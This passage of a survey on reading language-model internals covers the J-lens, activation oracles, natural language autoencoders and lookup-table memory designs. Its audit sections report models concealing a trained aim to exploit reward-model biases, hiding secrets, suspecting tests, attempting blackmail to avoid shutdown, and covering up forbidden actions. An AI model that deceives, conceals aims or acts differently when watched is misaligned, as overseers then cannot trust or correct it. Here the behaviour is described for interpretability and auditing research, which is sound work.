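| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

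The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. The result for reports follows partly from the method, because Gurnee and colleagues derived the J-lens from effects on what a model says. The result for two-step questions is more informative, because the derivation doesn't require a model to reason with the same directions.

### What the model does without the J-space

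Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read its task. When asked for the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, its answer before the swap. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. Eight passages gave much the same results.

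"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it had no effect. A word in the readout can therefore be correct without affecting what the model does next, just as a probe can read a property that the model doesn't use.

In another experiment, the model used information that was missing from the readout. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 such passages with three different tasks. In one of them, the lines were about 46 characters long.

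| Task | Number words in the readout | Result | After changing the forties to the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | line breaks in about the right place | no change |
| Give the number of characters | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | at still more positions | F | S |

The model represented the count in all three cases, but the count appeared in the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it in a further step. Gurnee and colleagues describe processing that bypasses the J-space as automatic, such as continuing text, wrapping lines and recalling a single fact. Parts of a calculation can also be automatic. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping 4 or 17 in its J-space had practically no effect, while swapping the intermediate results 21 or 42 changed the answer.

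To test the distinction more broadly, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that the ablation would not simply stop it from saying the answer. The ablation changed far fewer of the model's predictions on ordinary text than on two-step questions, where the heaviest version reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model did nearly as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review is positive and finding an answer in a given passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, scoring well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning.

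The results for recalling single facts don't fit the distinction neatly. After the ablation, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer, fell below Haiku's. Recognising a fact may need less of the J-space than producing it, or the ablation may damage free answers for other reasons. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which tasks need the J-space, and they suggest defining automatic processing in a model as processing that doesn't need it. That definition would be precise, but calling a task automatic would no longer explain why the model can still do it after the ablation.

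### Thoughts that the output does not mention

The J-lens is useful to auditors when a model's output leaves out something important. In one test, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply. At a position inside the results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it.

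Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The Jacobian lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even on unrelated prompts such as sums. Those words never appeared in the top 25 for a version of the model without that training. The logit lens did not show either word.

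In a third case, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. The researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

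Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, doubts that this result isolates the effect of an unspoken thought. Removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and if it hasn't written that it is being tested, it may behave differently for the rest of its reply. The ablation may therefore have changed the model's behavior through what it wrote. The two-step questions avoid this problem because their effect appears in the next word.

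A word can also appear in the readout just because the prompt mentions it. When Gurnee and colleagues mentioned a concept in a prompt without asking the model to use it, the concept usually topped the readout somewhere while the model copied an unrelated sentence. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. An auditor who sees "blackmail" in a readout should first check whether the word is in the prompt.

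### Reviews and reproductions

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. Anthropic published invited responses to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. One is capacity, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. They suspect the figure of 25 is too high because several words may describe one idea, and the experiments with word lists support this.

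Nanda is less interested in the comparison with a global workspace. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, posted on LessWrong, he writes that the J-space captures something significant whether or not it resembles one. He regards the J-lens as a rough approximation to a model's real working memory, better for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and the answer doesn't affect how well anyone can read the activations.

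Nanda and two students also reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts to compute the lens. On some two-step prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step at the same layers, so the evidence that the two steps are separate may be weaker in Qwen than in Claude.

They also found that Qwen's single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might have been prose or the start of a song. Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, but it shows how much a readout depends on which words or phrases have their own token. An English vocabulary might have hidden this finding.

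*J-Space* reports a smaller reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article doesn't report a swap on Gemma, so it confirms the readout but doesn't show whether the concept affects the model's answer.

An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test covered the two smallest versions, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model itself would predict next. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. More data and other settings did not change the outcome.

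This is weak evidence against the method, because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of the three lenses on that measure in Claude. They see this as an advantage, since a lens that predicts the output well tends to hide the steps before it. However, the J-lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. Nobody checked whether it could find intermediate steps that these models don't write out, and the models may be too small to take many. It is not yet known how the J-space depends on a model's size.

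### Missing words and noisy layers

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it can't name a concept whose name is several tokens long. In the email scenario it showed "black", which the reader has to recognise as the start of "blackmail". On a question whose unspoken step was photosynthesis, it showed "phot". A list of tokens also doesn't show how they are related, and neither did the neurons for "Gospel", "author" and "John". "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could refer to a spider's eight legs or to a story about eight spiders.

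Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the first problem with a template lens. They had Claude write short passages, each leading up to a particular word, then averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear and corrected for what all the passages have in common. With about 12,700 words, this lens read "blackmail" directly. Exchanging Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which could not be done by swapping the first tokens of their names. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

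The J-lens also produces mostly noise in the first third of the network. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what is there. *R-lens* supports the second explanation for at least some cases. It changes how gradients pass backwards through the network when researchers compute the Jacobian, so that fewer errors build up. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page that distributes the lenses, explains that this leaves the model's own computation unchanged. The R-lens gave clearer readouts from early layers and found some relevant concepts that the J-lens had missed entirely.

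In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens further in *Circuits Updates* with the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in its texts the same weight, although some produce very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.8 according to one cluster's Jacobian, but lowers it by 1 according to the Jacobian of a noisy cluster of the same size. The plain average is −0.1, which hides the connection. If training gives the noisy cluster a weight of 0 and the other a weight of 1, the result is 0.8.

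The J++ lens also includes the R-lens's change and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still one linear map per layer, so it can directly replace the J-lens.

### What an empty readout proves

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model represents its situation as a test, but the J-lens lists no words such as "fake" or "test". The concept may be absent, but it may also take several tokens to name, be in a layer that the lens reads badly, or rank just below the auditor's cut-off.

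Even a perfect reading of the J-space would be incomplete, because a model can use information that never enters it. The character counts are the clearest example. Gurnee and colleagues found another when they took a probe for the past tense and removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. Past-tense sentences still moved the probe's output by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" ranked far down the readout. They warn that harmful behaviour that training has made routine might also bypass the J-space.

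How much an empty readout proves therefore depends on how often the lens shows the concept when the model is using it. Say that the auditor begins with even odds, and that the lens shows the concept in 80 per cent of cases where the model is using it and in 5 per cent of cases where it isn't. The probability that the model is using the concept after an empty readout is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

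This is useful evidence. But if the model uses the concept automatically and the lens never shows it, the first number rises from 0.2 to 1. The probability is then 1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

She can estimate the first rate for a task like the two-step questions, where researchers know which step the model has to take. To estimate it for a hidden aim or an unspoken suspicion, she would need cases in which she already knew the model had one. She also can't tell from an empty readout what the weights contain, because a dangerous fact the model has memorised may not appear in its activations until a prompt calls for it.

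## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can show how concepts are related, which the J-lens's lists of words cannot. Researchers have therefore trained language models that take an activation as input and describe it in English. People can read these descriptions without training in interpretability, but a language model can write a fluent description of something that isn't in the activation.

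### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by finetuning a copy of the target, the model they wanted to study. Each question to the oracle contains some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, near the start of the network, the researchers add a saved activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h:

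h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector is always as long as h. With h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), the oracle continues from (3, 9).

This training needs questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received before a conversation, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens the activations came from.

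They then tested the oracle on models with secrets, which Cywiński and colleagues had built in 2025 to study how to elicit hidden knowledge:

- Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it.
- Other versions of Gemma answered as if the user were of a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions in the prompt without revealing them.

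Cywiński and colleagues had already tried to uncover these secrets with tools that read a model's internals, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The oracle did better than all of them, finding the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool, and the coded instruction in 59 per cent, compared with 52. But on one of the three tasks, the best method that used only the model's text did better still. It made the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

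An oracle could also pass some tests by reconstructing the prompt from the activation and answering from that text alone, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues finetuned the target models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave each model a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle to name the person's favourite food or sport from the model's activations. On the open models, the oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a model without oracle training. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was right 35 per cent of the time. The answer wasn't in the prompt and the oracle had never seen the biographies, so the extra right answers must have come from the activations.

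Accuracy was low, but the facts may have been hard to read. The finetuned models correctly answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people, yet did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

Oracles also produce guesses. This one had no training in expressing uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. For example, if an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible but unsupported "yes".

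### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such systems for several Claude models. Each consists of two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and each training step works as follows:

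1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers save one activation from a middle or late layer.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives this activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that ends at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a vector.
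4. The squared distance between this vector and the original activation is the error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

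Here h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average of all activations. Suppose the average squared distance from the activations is 0.8 to h̄ and 0.2 to their reconstructions. Then FVE = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Always guessing h̄ would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The systems in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not depend on whether the text is readable English. In early experiments, some verbalisers began writing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text and lists what a language model would probably be thinking about at that point, and the researchers train both models on these lists. This alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from this style.

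Because nobody has to think of a question first, the descriptions can reveal things researchers weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The team suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

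The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and it may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

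A second edit avoided that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt's instructions offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often. This edit named no number, so it is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

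### Looking for a hidden aim

The most demanding audit used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

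The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, so finding the chocolate wasn't enough. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

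The tool made success several times more likely, but at least 85 per cent of these audits still failed. Ordinary search worked well when the documents were available. Agents that could search only the pretraining texts often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage.

The successful descriptions may not have come from the activations. The autoencoder's training texts didn't mention the invented study, but the researchers had started the autoencoder from a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so the verbaliser's weights already contained the study. A faint cue in the activation might have been enough for the verbaliser to produce the rest from its weights. One result suggests that the activations did matter. Autoencoders for a later layer named individual biases but did not mention reward models, although their weights presumably contained the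 same information. Either source may be good enough for an auditor who only wants to know what is in the weights.

### Suspicions and other things a model does not report

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each reply and flagged the reply if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of replies in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations on Claude.ai, they flagged under 1 per cent of replies.

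Nobody can check directly what the model suspected, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion. When they made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests as often as before or less often. Adding or subtracting an activation direction for being tested also changed the number of mentions as expected. The count is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but it doesn't show how strongly the model suspected it was being tested.

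The descriptions can also understate how often a model suspects it is being tested. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, they revealed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. They didn't mention a test even next to a sentence in which the model had written that it might be in one, so an auditor who relied on them alone would have missed that suspicion.

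Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain more than the model will report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, guess a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Its activations therefore held information that it didn't use or didn't report when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so this gap may be small in stronger models.

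### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

A verbaliser could describe every activation about France as being about Italy, and vice versa. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it could rebuild both kinds of activation perfectly, giving an FVE of 1 even though every description was false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A complete swap of descriptions is unlikely because the verbaliser starts from sensible summaries, but smaller errors are common. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such a detail can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject.

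In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common invented details are. They took descriptions from four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, split them into separate claims, and found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This is a strict count, since a claim may be true of the model's internal state without support in the text. But some errors were plain, such as a description that gave three wrong names for a musician whose real name appeared in the text as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

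A judge who saw only one of these descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description's general content can therefore be right even if most of its details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specifics.

A true statement can also earn no reward. Lek and colleagues show that, when all activations have length 1, the smallest average error a reconstructor can achieve from a description is

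2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Without any description, μ is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two also average (0, 0), so the error is still 2. The verbaliser gains nothing by writing it.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to tell that the original was (1, 0), so the description now earns a reward. In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

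More training of the usual kind doesn't solve the problem. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. For instance, later descriptions were less likely to mention how Qwen might have solved a mathematical problem.

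The verbaliser can also score well by quoting the original text, even if the quotation contains nothing about the model's reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without any description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range of the Claude systems, although the models differ.

### Separating readings from inventions

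Researchers have several ways to check a description, and each detects a different kind of error.

| Check | What it can reveal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the claims with the original text | Invented names, quotations and events | Claims about the model's aims or suspicions may be false |
| Paraphrase or translate the description, then rebuild the activation | Codes hidden in the exact wording | A consistent swap, such as Italy for France, would survive |
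| Ask about facts that only the target has learned | Whether answers come from the target or from the describing model's memory | The result may not carry over to other facts |
| Compare it with the description of a similar text | Whether it contains more than the general topic | False details may also tell the two texts apart |
| Edit the description and change the activation to match | Whether the edited content can affect behaviour | The rest of the description may be wrong |

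Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes. Shuffling the description's paragraphs, rewording them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. Shortening the description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE a lot, but that also removes real information.

To compare similar texts, Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge reads one of the two descriptions and says who lent the book. If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 with the right description and 0.2 with the other, the score is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 nats. If both descriptions mention only a loan between friends, the score is 0. Training raised the average score from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats, so the descriptions became more specific to their texts.

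The describing model's own knowledge is harder to rule out as a source of its descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues could rule it out for their invented biographies because the oracle had never seen them. An auditor who studies a real model usually has no facts that are new to the describing model. Lek and colleagues cite one study in which descriptions reflected what the describing model already knew. They cite another in which autoencoders with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well but wrote descriptions that differed in plausibility.

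Checking single claims is also difficult. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately, because one description can mix true and false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to tell them apart by deleting one claim at a time and rebuilding the activation from the rest. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers give these more weight.

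Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by using another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during training. Doing this for the last 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the verbaliser mostly avoided errors by becoming vague. For instance, it described a Korean language programme's event as an academic event that probably took place at a university.

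Describing one activation takes hundreds of tokens, so checking every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the work by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped to detect answers that Qwen had made up, because signs of this appeared throughout the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one token and the averaging diluted them.

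### Why two large teams changed their priorities

The two teams behind much of this field have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards complete understanding had disappointed them. Dictionaries still left large errors, and networks compensated for damaged parts, which made experiments hard to interpret. Existing methods also struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools, whose behaviour the team most wanted to explain.

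Some interpretability researchers now choose a concrete task, try the simplest method first and judge their work by the result. Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but it often recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases. This showed that the original result was misleading, without requiring a full account of how the model works. The researchers had computed the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

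A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models were also doing more reasoning without writing it down.

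Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, but considers them too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Because the autoencoders' descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic's researchers try to confirm findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

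### The case for continuing with the complete programme

*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this approach appealing but flawed. It describes the older programme as a slow bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. Research that has to show results on today's tasks may never produce such understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that a task can mislead, since a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions might do very well on a benchmark but fail to detect real deception.

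The tests of natural language autoencoders support part of this case. These tools describe the content of an activation, but many safety questions are about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which an account of the mechanism could answer directly. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they used the description to judge whether the mark had caused the mistake. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They also cite a study in which several tools that read activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change the model's behaviour.

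The verbaliser is also a large network that nobody understands in detail. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor trigger, which a model may be unable to describe even though mechanistic methods can detect it.

The complete programme also aims for a description of the network that holds for every input, which these tools can't provide. Anthropic researchers were still working towards this in August 2026, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described the hope of reading a network like a computer program. An auditor could in principle use such a description to show that a model lacks a certain fact or aim. Reading descriptions of activations, even thousands of them, can't tell her what an unread activation or an untested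 prompt would have shown.

That goal is far off, since the model in that study had only one layer. Nanda, Engels and colleagues regard the work as "one bet among several" and propose judging it, like everything else, by its results on real tasks. One suitable task would be to distinguish a model that never saw a topic in training from one that has learned to hide what it knows about it. Researchers already have models of both kinds, so they could check the answers.

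## Moving facts out of the weights into databases and lookup tables

Developers can train a model to keep facts in a separate place instead of trying to read them out of the finished network. Early versions gave the model an outside store to consult. kNN-LM (2020) adjusted the model's predictions using similar examples from the store, and RETRO (2022) let the model attend to retrieved passages, as Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Co-LMLM*.

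Three newer designs go further and build the lookup into training. Limited memory language models query a database of written facts, while memory layers and DeepSeek's Engram fetch vectors from large trained tables. Anyone can read the database. Researchers can find out which rows of the vector tables the network uses, but not what information those rows hold.

### A database of written facts

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look facts up instead of memorising them. To continue "The capital of France is", a model writes a query with two parts, "France" and "Capital". A program finds the closest match in the database and inserts "Paris" into the text, and the model continues from there.

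The researchers first had to mark up the training text. GPT-4o annotated a small sample with queries and answers, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that sample annotated the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. The annotations also became the database, with 54.6 million facts. In simplified form, a marked-up sentence looks like this:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

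Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where the sum leaves out the values that the database returns. The model therefore gets no practice in producing the bracketed date from memory. The second date does count, but the model can copy it from a few words earlier.

The models had between 124 and 382 million parameters. The largest scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0, and the much larger Llama 2 7B scored 34.0. The gain was smaller on T-REx, a test of completing factual sentences, where the score rose from 52.0 to 58.1 per cent. The method requires annotating the whole corpus, and each query the model writes uses extra tokens.

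Written queries are brittle because the model has to phrase them much as the database does. Feldman and colleagues replaced the queries with a vector from the model's last layer, and the three-part facts with short pieces of text. Their 360-million-parameter model scored 21.2 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary model and 5.6 for their rebuilt version of the earlier design. The search keys are no longer readable, but each one still leads to readable text and a source document.

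### A table that the network searches

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a transformer's MLP layers with a search through a shared table. Each slot has a key vector and a value vector, as a neuron does in Geva and colleagues' account of MLP layers, but the table has far more slots and uses only a few at a time. The layer turns its input into a query q and computes

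I = the k slots whose keys score highest against q

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = s V_I

K_I and V_I are the keys and values of the selected slots. If the best three keys score 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output y is the weighted sum of their values.

Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. Two sets of 1,024 half-keys give 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations. The layer scores the 2,048 halves and combines only the best ones.

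Training needs no annotated text because next-token prediction adjusts the keys and values along with the other weights. It also determines which slots help produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so nobody has to assign them. At every token, the layer computes a query and adds a weighted sum of values to the residual stream, which later layers turn into a word.

Adding a table of a million slots to a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its accuracy on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, from 7.8 to 13.7 per cent. With 64 million slots, or 128 billion extra parameters, accuracy reached 20.8 per cent. A model with 8 billion parameters gained less, rising from 25.2 to 27.1 per cent with 64 billion extra parameters. Memory layers do little arithmetic but use a lot of memory and move a lot of data. Berges and colleagues wrote their own graphics-processor routines, which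 ran six times faster than the standard ones, but they still expect large-scale use to take substantial engineering.

### A table indexed by short phrases

Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), computes the addresses of its rows from the last two or three tokens of the text instead of searching for them. At the word "France" in "The capital of France is", the phrases "of France" and "capital of France" each go through eight hash functions, and each function turns the phrase into a row number. The model joins the resulting 16 rows into one vector.

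The same phrase always leads to the same rows, whatever the text is about, so a gate decides how much of the result to use:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

h is the current activation, d is its number of dimensions, W_K is a trained matrix and σ maps its input to between 0 and 1. The module adds α × W_V e to the residual stream, where α is the gate and W_V is another trained matrix. A small extra step mixes in neighbouring positions. Without learned scaling, α = σ(√d × cosine). With 2,560 dimensions, √d is about 50.6, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate value of 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.01. In the researchers' examples, the gate opened at the end of fixed expressions such as "Princess of Wales".

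To test the design fairly, Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 routed experts from a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion. They trained both versions on the same 262 billion tokens. The table raised the score on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, from 48.8 to 50.7, but it raised the score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, by more, from 50.9 to 55.9. They think that with the table, the early layers don't have to do the kind of name-joining seen in the athlete study, which leaves more layers for everything else.

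Because the addresses depend only on the text, a computer can keep the table in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor and fetch the rows in advance. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed generation by at most 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek has since given *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) 196 billion parameters of Engram tables, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gated table.

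A network doesn't always use such a table. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models that learned to keep the gates closed. Deleting the tables changed their prediction error on ordinary prose by less than 0.02 per cent. The paper suggests two likely causes: the models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and too many phrases shared each row.

### Addressable storage and readable storage

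A store can sit outside the processor that runs the network and still be unreadable. Engram's rows are weights that have meaning only within the network that trained with them. *TF-Engram* (2026) contrasts Engram, which puts its vectors straight into the model's activations, with systems that retrieve raw text.

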